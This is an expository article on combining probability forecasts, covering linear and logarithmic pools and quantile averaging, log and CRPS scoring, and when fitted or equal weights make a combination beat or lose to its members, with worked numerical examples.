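# Combining predictive densities: when the best weights are hard to find, and when the combination is worse than its members

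## Predictive densities, scores and the ways to combine them

Density combination merges several probability forecasts of the same quantity into one. For example, an economist with three models of next year's inflation, each with its own spread of possible values, can average them with weights learned from past performance. This weighted average of the densities is the most common rule, and its best weights are easy to find. Under both of the usual accuracy measures, the problem is convex and has a single best value, although it is commonly described as non-convex. The combined forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. Its weakness is calibration, because averaging forecasts whose stated uncertainty is correct produces one whose stated uncertainty is too large. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, many of which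 make the best weights harder to find.

The Bank of England has published density forecasts of inflation and output growth every quarter since 1996, as "fan charts" with bands that cover 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the forecast probability. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has combined its respondents' distributions with equal weights since 1968. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) note in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* that the choice of weights attracted little attention for much of that time.

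### Densities and calibration

A predictive density is a curve $f$ over the possible values of a future quantity. The area under the curve across any range is the forecast probability that the quantity falls there. The usual example is the bell-shaped normal density $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$, which has mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The area to the left of a value $y$ is the predictive distribution function, or CDF, $F(y)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $y$ increases. Its inverse is the quantile function $Q(u)$, the value that the quantity falls below with probability $u$, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median.

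Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and checking it takes many forecasts. The standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome, $u=F(y)$. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10 per cent quantile, another tenth between the 10 and 20 per cent quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. Suppose outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ but the forecaster keeps issuing $N(0,4)$, which is twice as wide. About 82 per cent of the PIT values then land between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of half, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. With $N(0,0.25)$, which is half as wide as the true distribution, the share is about 26 per cent and the histogram is U-shaped. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, add that a biased forecast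 tilts the histogram to one side.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use the variance of the PIT to measure the dispersion that a hump-shaped or U-shaped histogram shows. A uniform PIT has variance 1/12. They call a forecast overdispersed, or too wide for the errors made, if its PIT variance is below 1/12, and underdispersed if it is above.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, as one of their examples shows. The outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, each drawn from $N(0,1)$. A forecaster who sees the signal $\mu$ issues $N(\mu,1)$. A forecaster who knows only the long-run record issues $N(0,2)$ every time. Both forecasts have flat PIT histograms, but the first is sharper, meaning more concentrated, and so gives a user more information. The usual aim is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

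### Two scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Two proper scoring rules are the most common in work on density combination.

The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, $\log f(y)$, and higher is better. Its expected shortfall against the true density $g$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{E}[\log g(y)-\log f(y)]$, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole CDF with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

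$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

In the signal-and-noise example, the informed forecaster has a higher expected log score than the other (−1.42 against −1.77) and a lower expected CRPS (0.56 against 0.80), where lower is better. Both scores therefore distinguish the two forecasts, which the PIT cannot do.

The log score and the CRPS differ most when the outcome is far from the forecast. Under a forecast of $N(0,1)$, an outcome of 4 has a log score of −8.9 and a CRPS of 3.4; an outcome of 6 has a log score of −18.9 and a CRPS of 5.4. Here the log score worsens with the square of the miss and the CRPS roughly in proportion to it, so a single outcome far out in a thin tail can dominate an average log score.

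The CRPS can also be written as $\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Replacing the absolute difference with other distance-like functions gives the family of kernel scores. This family includes the Brier score for yes-or-no events (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0), but not the log score.

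### Three pools

A pool is a rule that combines several predictive distributions, called its members, into one. The resulting distribution is also called a pool. Let the members have densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the densities:

$$f(y)=\sum_i w_i f_i(y).$$

Its CDF is the same average of the members' CDFs. Drawing from it amounts to picking a member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing from that member. If the members have means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the pool has

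$$\bar\mu=\sum_i w_i\mu_i,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The last term is the penalty for members that centre on different values. It is one case of disagreement, which is the weighted average distance between the members' distributions, measured by whichever score is in use.

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the densities, rescaled so that its total area is one:

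$$f(y)=\frac{\prod_i f_i(y)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i(z)^{w_i}\,dz}.$$

A low value from one member lowers the combined value far more in a logarithmic pool than in a linear pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has a two-outcome example in which one expert gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the event a probability of about 0.03, and the linear pool gives it 0.25. Aastveit and colleagues rank the logarithmic pool as the second most used among economists, after the linear pool.

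The quantile average works sideways. At each probability level it averages the values that the members place there:

$$Q(u)=\sum_i w_i Q_i(u).$$

The linear pool of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, with a weight of one half each, has two peaks of height 0.20, close to −2 and 2, and its density falls to 0.05 at zero. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $1+4=5$, although each member has variance 1.

For the logarithmic pool, the square root of the product of the two densities is proportional to

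$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac14\big[(y+2)^2+(y-2)^2\big]\Big)=e^{-2}\,e^{-y^2/2},$$

and rescaling removes the constant $e^{-2}$, which leaves $N(0,1)$. The quantile average arrives at the same place by another road. The members' quantiles are $-2+z_u$ and $2+z_u$, where $z_u$ is the quantile of $N(0,1)$, and their average is $z_u$.

The scores depend on where the outcome falls.

| Forecast | Log score, outcome 0 | CRPS, outcome 0 | Log score, outcome 2 | CRPS, outcome 2 |
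|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member $N(-2,1)$ | −2.92 | 1.45 | −8.92 | 3.44 |
| Member $N(2,1)$ | −2.92 | 1.45 | −0.92 | 0.23 |
| Linear pool | −2.92 | 0.73 | −1.61 | 1.12 |
| Logarithmic pool and quantile average, $N(0,1)$ | −0.92 | 0.23 | −2.92 | 1.45 |

If the two forecasters hold rival theories, one of which is right, the outcome will be near −2 or 2 and the linear pool is the better summary. If each has a noisy reading of the same thing, the truth may well lie between them, and the single narrow peak is better. The two scores also differ when the outcome is 0. The linear pool's log score is then no better than a member's, because the log score depends only on the density at that point, but its CRPS is half a member's, because the pool puts equal probability on each side of zero.

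The logarithmic pool and the quantile average coincide here only because the two members have the same spread. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, compare averaging densities with averaging quantiles using the pair $N(1,0.25^2)$ and $N(3,0.5^2)$. At equal weights the linear pool again has two peaks, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.08. The quantile average is $N(2,0.375^2)$, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members' values. The logarithmic pool is also normal, but it is closer to the narrower member, with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.32. The quantile average of normal members is always normal, which helps if the normal shape is right but is a handicap if normality was assumed only for convenience.

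### What changes when the forecast is a distribution

Most of the older work on combining forecasts concerns point forecasts, which are single numbers without a spread. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose the weights that minimize the error variance of the combined forecast. Aastveit and colleagues explain in their survey that these weights are the least-squares estimates from regressing the outcomes on the forecasts, constrained to sum to one.

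The two members above have means of −2 and 2. If we combine only these means, with weight $w$ on the second member, the combined forecast is $4w-2$. For four past outcomes of 2, 2, 2 and −2, the total squared error is a parabola in $w$ with its lowest point at $w=0.75$, where the combined forecast is 1. Changing the weight only moves the forecast between −2 and 2.

When full distributions are combined, the effect of the same weight of 0.75 depends on the pool. The linear pool has a peak of height 0.30 near 2 and one of 0.10 near −2, while the logarithmic pool and the quantile average are both $N(1,1)$, which peaks at 1, a value that never occurred. All three have mean 1. Over the four outcomes, the average log score is −1.48 for the linear pool and −2.42 for $N(1,1)$. If all four outcomes had been 1, the linear pool would have scored −1.70 and $N(1,1)$ would have scored −0.92. Changing the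 weights of a density combination can change its centre, width, tails and number of peaks, and the best weights depend on the pool and on the score.

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the linear pool back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Score-optimal weights owe their popularity to Hall and Mitchell (2007), in *Combining density forecasts*, who chose the weights that maximise the pool's average log score over past outcomes and so, in a long record, minimise its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For $T$ past occasions, with $f_{it}$ the density of member $i$ on occasion $t$, the problem is

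$$\max_{w}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(\sum_i w_i f_{it}(y_t)\Big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

### One peak or several

With two members there is one free weight, so we can plot the average past score as a curve over weights from 0 to 1. The curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. A concave curve may have a flat top, but it cannot have two separate peaks, so a procedure that starts anywhere and keeps climbing ends at the best score. Maximising a concave function over the permitted weights is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global. For a score where lower is better, the same holds for minimising a convex function.

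Two forecasters and two days are enough to show both kinds of curve. On each day both forecasts are normal and centred on the outcome, so they differ only in width. Forecaster A has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the first day and 1 on the second, and forecaster B has 1 and then 0.3. Let $w$ be the weight on A, with forecasts measured by the log score.

Under the quantile average, the combined standard deviation is $1-0.75w$ on the first day and $0.3+0.7w$ on the second. The average log score falls from −0.32 at $w=0$ to −0.47 near $w=0.45$, then rises to −0.23 at $w=1$, so both ends are local optima. A hill-climbing procedure that starts at $w=0.3$ moves to $w=0$ and stops there, with all the weight on B, although A alone scores higher.

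The linear pool of the same forecasts has the same scores at $w=0$ and $w=1$, where only one member remains. Between these weights, its score rises smoothly to a single maximum of −0.07 at $w=0.55$ and then falls. The curve has this shape because the pool's density at each outcome is linear in $w$, and the logarithm of a linear function is concave. The same argument applies to densities that aren't normal and to any number of days.

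Replacing the log score with the CRPS makes fitting the quantile average's weight a convex problem. In this example, its average CRPS falls in a straight line from 0.152 at $w=0$ to 0.146 at $w=1$, so the only optimum is at $w=1$. Convexity also holds generally. Fakoor and colleagues point out that fitting quantile-average weights to a grid of quantile levels, which approximates the CRPS, is a linear program, a standard type of convex problem. Whether the problem is convex therefore depends on both the pool and the score.

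A curve can also fail the straight-line test and still have one peak, as the bell curve does, so a non-convex problem may have only one optimum, but this is not guaranteed. With two members, a forecaster can plot the curve and see how many peaks it has. With ten members, a grid of weights in steps of 0.05 has about ten million points, and a forecaster who uses a climbing procedure can't check the result against a plot.

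## When a combination scores worse than its average, best or worst member

A combination can score worse than the weighted average of its members' scores, its best member, or even its worst member. In the earlier example with $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, the linear pool's log score for an outcome of 2 was −1.61, which is worse than the better member's −0.92 but better than the members' average score of −4.92.

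The average is the expected score of a forecaster who picks one member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. It is a reasonable benchmark because forecasters usually learn which member was best only afterwards.

### The guarantee against the average

Under the log score, the linear pool never scores below the weighted average of its members. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality:

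$$\log\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i(y)\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i\log f_i(y).$$

The inequality holds at every outcome $y$, so it also holds for the total score over any record and for the expected score, whatever the true distribution. Since a weighted average is never below its lowest term, the pool cannot score below its worst member. In *Combining Inflation Density Forecasts*, Kascha and Ravazzolo (2009) prove the inequality for both the linear and the logarithmic pool and describe it as insurance against choosing a bad model.

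The proof for the CRPS uses squares instead of logarithms. At each threshold $z$, the gap between the linear pool's CDF and the step function at the outcome is the weighted average of the members' gaps, and the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools* (Krüger, 2012) gives this proof and a similar one for the quadratic score of a density, $2f(y)-\int f(z)^2dz$, where higher is better.

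Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, extend the result to every kernel score. They treat each forecast and the outcome as points in a space where the kernel score is half the squared distance between forecast and outcome. The linear pool of two forecasts lies on the straight line between them. Because squared distance is a convex function of position, the pool's score is never worse than the weighted average of the two forecasts' scores.

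### The size of the gain

Under a kernel score we can also say exactly how much better the pool is than the average. For the CRPS with two members, let $a$ and $b$ be the members' gaps at some threshold, and let $w$ be the weight on the first. Then

$$\big(wa+(1-w)b\big)^2=wa^2+(1-w)b^2-w(1-w)(a-b)^2 .$$

Both gaps contain the same step function, which cancels in $a-b$ and leaves the difference between the two members' CDFs. Integrated over all thresholds, the last term therefore does not depend on the outcome. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the general version for any number of members and any kernel score $S$, where lower is better:

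$$S(F_w,y)=\sum_i w_i S(F_i,y)-D,\qquad D=\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,d(F_i,F_j).$$

Here $F_w$ is the linear pool and $d(F_i,F_j)$ is the distance between two members under the score in use. For the CRPS, this distance is $\int (F_i(z)-F_j(z))^2dz$. The total $D$ measures the disagreement among the members. The distance between $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ is 2.87, so with equal weights $D$ is a quarter of that, about 0.72. In the earlier table, the pool improved on the members' average CRPS by this amount, apart from rounding, both when the outcome was 0 and when it was 2.

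The linear pool's gain under the log score depends on the outcome. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the weighted arithmetic mean to the weighted geometric mean of the members' densities at that outcome. For an equal-weight pool of $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$, the gain is 0.06 if the outcome is 0 and 5.7 if the outcome is 6, where the narrow member's density is almost zero. Krüger's 2012 paper shows that when two normal members have different variances, the gain grows without limit as the outcome moves into the tail.

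On a single occasion, the pool can never score better than its best member under the log score, because an average of densities is no higher than the highest of them. The pool's density is at least $w_i f_i(y)$, so its log score is at most $-\log w_i$ below that of member $i$, or 0.69 for two equal weights. Under the CRPS, however, the pool can beat both members at once, as it did when the outcome was 0, midway between them.

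### Pools that match their scores

The logarithmic pool's gain under the log score does not depend on the outcome. Its log score is

$$\log f(y)=\sum_i w_i\log f_i(y)-\log Z,\qquad Z=\int\prod_i f_i(z)^{w_i}\,dz .$$

A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so $Z$ is at most the area under the linear pool, which is 1. The gain $-\log Z$ is therefore never negative and is the same for every outcome. For $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ we found earlier that $Z=e^{-2}$, so the gain is 2.

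So the linear pool has a constant gain under kernel scores and the logarithmic pool has one under the log score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that these are two cases of one rule. They consider forecasts over a finite list of outcomes and scores where higher is better. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who believes the probabilities $p$ and reports them, and let $g(p)$ be the gradient of $G$, which contains one slope $g_j(p)$ for each outcome $j$. Any proper score can then take the form

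$$s(p;j)=\big[G(p)-g(p)\cdot p\big]+g_j(p),$$

in which only the last term depends on the outcome. The pool that matches the score is the forecast $p^*$ whose slopes are the weighted averages of the members' slopes, $g(p^*)=\sum_i w_i\,g(p_i)$. For the quadratic score, $2p_j-\sum_k p_k^2$, the slopes are $2p_j$ and the matching pool is the linear pool. For the log score the slopes are $\log p_j+1$, and the matching pool is the logarithmic pool, once we rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

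By their Theorem 4.1, the matching pool, where it exists, beats the weighted average of its members' scores by the same amount on every outcome. That amount is positive unless all members with positive weight agree. It doesn't vary because the only terms in the formula above that depend on the outcome cancel when we subtract the members' average score from the pool's.

By the same theorem, no other forecast has a larger guaranteed gain. If some other forecast $q$ gained at least as much as $p^*$ in its worst case, it would score at least as well as $p^*$ on every outcome, because the gain of $p^*$ is the same everywhere. Someone who believed $p^*$ could then report $q$ without lowering their expected score, which contradicts the assumption that only an honest report gets the best expected score.

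In the paper's opening example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10, 25 and 70 per cent. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35 per cent, and its quadratic score beats the members' average by 0.13 whether or not the hurricane hits. The logarithmic pool gives 31 per cent and beats the members' average log score by 0.17 in either case. Under the log score, the linear pool beats the average by 0.30 if the hurricane hits but by only 0.10 if it misses.

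Krüger's 2026 paper extends the match between the linear pool and the quadratic score to all kernel scores, including the CRPS. Of all distributions over a finite set of outcomes, the linear pool has the smallest average distance from its members.

### Mismatches, and pools worse than every member

A pool that does not match the score may still have a guarantee, as the linear pool does under the log score, but not every such pool has one. Neyman and Roughgarden give two small counterexamples, both with two possible outcomes and equal weights.

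The first example uses the linear pool and the spherical score, which is the probability of the outcome divided by $\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$. One member reports (0, 1), the other reports (0.2, 0.8), and the first outcome occurs. The members score 0 and 0.243, an average of 0.121. The linear pool with equal weights is (0.1, 0.9) and scores $0.1/\sqrt{0.82}=0.110$, which is below the average.

In the second, the members report (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), and again the first outcome occurs. Their quadratic scores are −0.62 and 0.5, which average −0.06. The logarithmic pool is (0.25, 0.75) and scores $0.5-0.625=-0.125$. The linear pool, which does match the quadratic score, is (0.3, 0.7) and scores 0.02.

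The same thing happens with continuous forecasts. Krüger's 2012 paper combines $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$ with equal weights, which makes the logarithmic pool $N(0,1.6)$. If the outcome is 2.5, the members' CRPS values are 1.94 and 1.57, and the pool's is 1.81, which is worse than the members' average of about 1.76.

In each of these examples the pool still scores better than its worse member, but over two occasions it can score worse than both. Suppose that the two members in the quadratic example swap reports on the second occasion and the same outcome occurs again. Each member then has a total score of −0.12, while the logarithmic pool has a total of −0.25. Swapping reports has the same effect whenever an equal-weight pool of two members scores below their average. If a pool with fixed weights always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members, its total can never be lower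 than every member's total.

The quantile average gives a natural example. Two normal forecasts are centred on the outcome on each of two days. Forecast A has a standard deviation of 1 on the first day and 3 on the second, and forecast B has the reverse. All weights are one half.

| Forecast | Log score, day 1 | Log score, day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.92 | −2.02 | −2.94 |
| B | −2.02 | −0.92 | −2.94 |
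| Quantile average | −1.61 | −1.61 | −3.22 |
| Linear pool | −1.32 | −1.32 | −2.65 |
| Logarithmic pool | −1.21 | −1.21 | −2.43 |

The quantile average has a standard deviation of 2 on both days. For a normal forecast centred on the outcome, the log score is a constant minus the logarithm of the standard deviation. Widening the good forecast from 1 to 2 lowers the score by $\log 2=0.69$, while narrowing the poor one from 3 to 2 raises it by only $\log 1.5=0.41$. This is also why the quantile average's weight curve had a local optimum at each end in the earlier two-day example. The linear and logarithmic pools both score better than A and B, as the guarantee implies when the members' totals are equal.

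Under the CRPS, the score of a normal forecast centred on the outcome is proportional to its standard deviation, so the quantile average ties exactly with A and B at a total of 0.93. The linear pool's total is 0.80. In general, the quantile average never has a worse CRPS than the weighted average of its members' scores, a result that Krüger's 2026 paper takes from Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013). This holds because the CRPS adds up a loss for each quantile, and each loss is a convex function of the quantile's value.

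Even a pool that always scores at least the weighted average of its members can end up worse than every member if its weights change over time. Suppose A and B continue to alternate, and each day a forecaster puts all the weight on the forecast that did better the day before. That forecast always has a standard deviation of 3 on the day it is used, so the forecaster scores −2.02 every day, while A and B each average −1.47. The guarantee still holds each day, but only against the average calculated with that day's weights. Kascha and Ravazzolo accordingly state their result for weights that do not depend on the data, such as equal weights.

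### Losing to the best member

No pool can promise to beat its best member, but the disagreement identity shows when the linear pool will do so under the CRPS. Let the better of two members have an average CRPS of $S_1$ and the other $S_2$, and let $d$ be the average distance between them. With weight $w$ on the weaker member, the pool's average CRPS is

$$S_1+w(S_2-S_1)-w(1-w)d .$$

At equal weights the pool's score is $S_1+\tfrac12(S_2-S_1)-\tfrac14 d$. The pool scores worse than the better member when the gap $S_2-S_1$ is more than half the distance $d$ between the members. If the members score 1.0 and 1.4, the gap is 0.4 and their average is 1.2. With a distance of 0.6, the pool scores $1.2-0.15=1.05$, which is worse than the better member. With a distance of 1.0, it scores $1.2-0.25=0.95$, which is better than both.

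A smaller weight on the weaker member can help even when equal weights do not. The pool's score first falls as $w$ rises from zero whenever the gap $S_2-S_1$ is less than $d$, and it is lowest at $w=\tfrac12-(S_2-S_1)/(2d)$. In the example with a distance of 0.6, the best weight on the weaker member is one sixth, which gives the pool a score of 0.983.

If the better member is the true distribution, the expected gap is exactly $d$, because the distance between a forecast and the truth is the difference between their expected scores. No weight on the weaker member then improves the expected score, and an equal-weight pool's expected score is worse than the truth's by $d/4$.

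Krüger's 2026 paper gives an example with real data, combining two joint forecasts of US consumer price inflation and GDP price inflation, one based on the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other on a statistical time-series model. The score is the energy score, a kernel score that extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. For the current quarter, the survey scored 1.10, the model 1.47 and the equal-weight pool 1.19. The members' average score was 1.285, so the disagreement was about 0.095 and the distance about 0.38. The gap of 0.37 between the members' scores was nearly as large as the distance, so only a very small weight on the model would have improved on the survey alone. At a horizon of one year, the model scored 1.67 and the survey 1.83, and the pool was again slightly worse than the better member, at 1.70.

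Large disagreement between members doesn't mean the pool will beat its best member. For current-quarter forecasts, disagreement made up 7 per cent of the pool's own expected score on average, but 47 per cent in the last quarter of 2008 and 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2020. In both quarters the survey correctly forecast lower inflation than the model, because its respondents had news from within the quarter that the model lacked. The pool scored much better than the average of its members in those quarters, but the survey also scored much better than the model.

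The same paper reports a simulation in which the outcome is the sum of three signals and noise, and each of three forecasters sees one signal. When the forecasters are equally good, each has a CRPS of about 1.05 and the equal-weight linear pool scores 0.96. When one forecaster is about 12 per cent better than the others, the pool still scores better than that forecaster, at 0.99 against 1.03. When that forecaster is about 30 per cent better, the pool scores worse, at 1.09 against 1.01.

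For the log score the condition concerns ratios of densities. Suppose that forecast $i$ has the best average log score, and move a small weight $\varepsilon$ from it to forecast $j$. The slope of the pool's average log score at $\varepsilon=0$ is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_{jt}(y_t)}{f_{it}(y_t)}-1 .$$

A little weight on $j$ therefore raises the pool's average log score only if the mean of $f_j/f_i$ over the outcomes exceeds 1. If it doesn't, no larger weight helps either, because the score is concave in the weight and so can't rise after starting flat or falling.

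If forecast $i$ is the true distribution, the expected ratio is $\int f_i(y)\,\frac{f_j(y)}{f_i(y)}\,dy=\int f_j(y)\,dy=1$. The slope is then zero, and no combination has a higher expected score than $i$ alone.

A forecast with a much worse average score can still pass this test. Suppose forecast $i$ is always $N(0,1)$ and forecast $j$ is always $N(0,9)$, and that nineteen outcomes are 0 and one is 4. The average log scores are −1.32 for $i$ and −2.06 for $j$. The ratio $f_j/f_i$ is one third at 0 but about 408 at 4, so its mean is about 21. With a weight of 5 per cent on $j$, the pool's average log score is −1.20, which is better than either member's. With equal weights it is −1.44, which is worse than the score of $i$ alone.

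In *Optimal prediction pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2011) combined six models of S&P 500 stock returns and found that some models that were clearly inferior on their own had positive weights in the best linear pool. They also showed that a model may be useful only in combination with others, since its best weight can drop to zero when other models are removed from the pool.

Krüger's 2012 paper simulated data from one of five simple time-series models and compared that true model with an equal-weight linear pool of all five. The models used the same equation, fitted to US data from different starting years, so they differed most where the economy had changed most. For industrial production and unemployment, a standard test on 120 months of forecasts detected the true model's advantage over the pool in only about 9 per cent of simulations. For the Treasury bill rate, where the five models differed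 widely, the figure was 69 per cent, rising to 94 per cent with 360 months of forecasts.

### How often equal-weight pools beat every model

In real applications, probably no model is exactly true. Kascha and Ravazzolo forecast quarterly inflation in the United States, Britain, Norway and New Zealand one, four and eight quarters ahead, using twelve models for each country, and scored the forecasts by log score. Combinations beat every individual model in several of the twelve country-horizon cases, but not in all. In eleven of the twelve, at least two of the combination methods outscored the strategy of picking whichever model had the best record so far.

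Krüger's 2012 paper makes 36 comparisons between eight autoregressive models and their equal-weight linear pool, one for each combination of four US variables, three forecast horizons and three scores (log, quadratic and CRPS). The variables are consumer prices, industrial production, the Treasury bill rate and unemployment, forecast one, three and six months ahead from January 1985 to November 2011. The eight models for each variable predict it from its own past values and sometimes from those of one other series. They differ in their choice of second series and in whether the estimation window is short or long.

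The pool beat all eight models in 18 of the 36 comparisons: ten of twelve under the log score, six of twelve under the quadratic score, and two of twelve under the CRPS. It never ranked below fifth out of nine. Under the log score, no single model was significantly better than the pool in any of 96 pairwise tests.

The difference is clearest for the Treasury bill rate. The four models with long estimation windows, which held half of the pool's weight, did much worse than the four with short ones. Under the quadratic score and the CRPS, the pool ranked fifth at every horizon, behind all four short-window models. Under the log score, it ranked first at one and three months and fourth at six months.

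## Weight problems with a single optimum

An equal-weight pool can score worse than its best member, but weights fitted to a past record cannot do worse on that record, because giving all the weight to that member is one of the options. The weight problem that Hall and Mitchell posed for the linear pool under the log score is nonlinear but convex. The same is true of the corresponding problems for the linear pool under the CRPS and for the logarithmic pool under the log score.

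### The linear pool under the log score

Write $P_t(w)=\sum_i w_i f_{it}$ for the density that the linear pool gave to the outcome on occasion $t$, where $f_{it}$ is member $i$'s density for it. Hall and Mitchell's weights maximise the average log score

$$L(w)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_t(w).$$

These weights also minimise the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, because the other term in the divergence, the true density's expected log score, does not depend on the weights. Researchers still use them as a benchmark for newer methods, as in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026).

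To see that $L$ is concave, take two members and let $w$ be the weight on the first. The first two derivatives are

$$L'(w)=\frac1T\sum_t\frac{f_{1t}-f_{2t}}{P_t(w)},\qquad L''(w)=-\frac1T\sum_t\left(\frac{f_{1t}-f_{2t}}{P_t(w)}\right)^2 .$$

With two members, the second derivative of the average log score with respect to the weight is minus an average of squares, so it is never positive. With more members, if the weights move in a direction $x$, whose entries must sum to zero, the second derivative is $-\frac1T\sum_t\big(\sum_i x_i f_{it}/P_t(w)\big)^2$, which is also never positive. Every local optimum is therefore a global one.

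The proof treats the members' densities as fixed numbers. A forecaster who estimates the members' means and variances together with the weights is fitting a mixture model, whose likelihood can have several local maxima. The two problems look alike, which may be one reason people describe the weight problem as non-convex.

### A three-outcome example

Suppose that forecasts A and B gave three past outcomes the following densities, and let $w$ be the weight on A.

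| Outcome | A | B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $0.1+0.3w$ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $0.3-0.2w$ |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $0.2$ |

The third outcome does not affect the choice of weight, because both forecasts gave it the same density. The slope of the average log score is zero where

$$\frac{0.3}{0.1+0.3w}=\frac{0.2}{0.3-0.2w},$$

which gives $w=7/12$, or 0.583. The average log score there is −1.532, compared with −1.535 at equal weights, −1.609 for A alone and −1.705 for B alone.

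We could solve this by hand only because the forecasts differed on just two occasions. Vasnev and Pauwels (2013), in *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, write the two-forecast problem in terms of A's relative advantage on each occasion, $\delta_t=(f_{1t}-f_{2t})/f_{2t}$. When there are two occasions and each forecast does better on one, the best weight is $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/(2\delta_1\delta_2)$, cut off at 0 and 1. Here the advantages are 3 and −2/3, and the formula again gives 7/12.

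They find no tractable formula for three or more occasions. Clearing the fractions in the slope condition leaves a polynomial whose degree is one less than the number of occasions on which the forecasts differ, and there is no general algebraic formula for the roots of polynomials above degree four. In practice, a computer finds the weights by iteration.

Concavity also makes it easy to check whether weights are optimal. They are if the average of $f_{it}/P_t(w)$ over the record is 1 for every member with a positive weight and at most 1 for every member with zero weight. At $w=7/12$, A's ratios are 1.455, 0.545 and 1, and B's are 0.364, 1.636 and 1, so both averages are 1.

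These averages also give an upper limit on how much other weights could improve the average log score. The score is a concave function of the weights, so it never rises above its tangent, and the improvement can't exceed the largest average minus 1. At equal weights the averages are 1.033 for A and 0.967 for B, so the improvement can be at most 0.033. The actual improvement is 0.003. We can still calculate this limit with ten members, when we can't plot the whole surface, because it needs only one average per member.

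### A multiplicative algorithm

A simple way to find the weights comes from Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, who wanted to combine the many respondents to the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their algorithm starts from positive weights, such as equal ones, and multiplies each weight by the average ratio from the optimality check:

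$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f_{it}}{P_t(w)} .$$

In the example, the pool's densities at equal weights are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. The new weight on A is

$$0.5\times\frac{0.4/0.25+0.1/0.2+0.2/0.2}{3}=0.5\times\frac{1.6+0.5+1}{3}=0.517,$$

and the new weight on B is 0.483. The weights still sum to one, and none can become negative.

If we draw each outcome by picking member $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then sampling from its density, $w_if_{it}/P_t(w)$ is the probability, given the value of outcome $t$, that it came from member $i$. The step sets each member's new weight to the average of these probabilities. For A, they are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, so its new weight is 0.517.

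Conflitti and colleagues prove that no step lowers the average log score. They construct a simpler function that equals the score at the current weights and lies on or below it everywhere else. The new weights maximise this function, so the score at the new weights is at least as high as before. In the example, the score rises from −1.5351 to −1.5341.

They did not analyse whether the weights always reach the optimum. *Statistical Properties of Nonparametric MLE under Laplace Noise* (2026) covers the same updates for a mixture of distributions with fixed locations and free weights. In that setting the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has one maximiser and the updates cannot converge to any other point.

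The algorithm is easy to program, but it can be slow. In the example, each step moves the weight on A about a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.583, so the weight is 0.574 after ten steps. All the starting weights must be positive, because a weight that starts at zero stays at zero.

### Ties and near-ties

Two sets of weights can tie for the best score only if they give the pool the same density at every past outcome. This happens when two members' densities match at every outcome, or when one member's densities are a weighted average of the others'.

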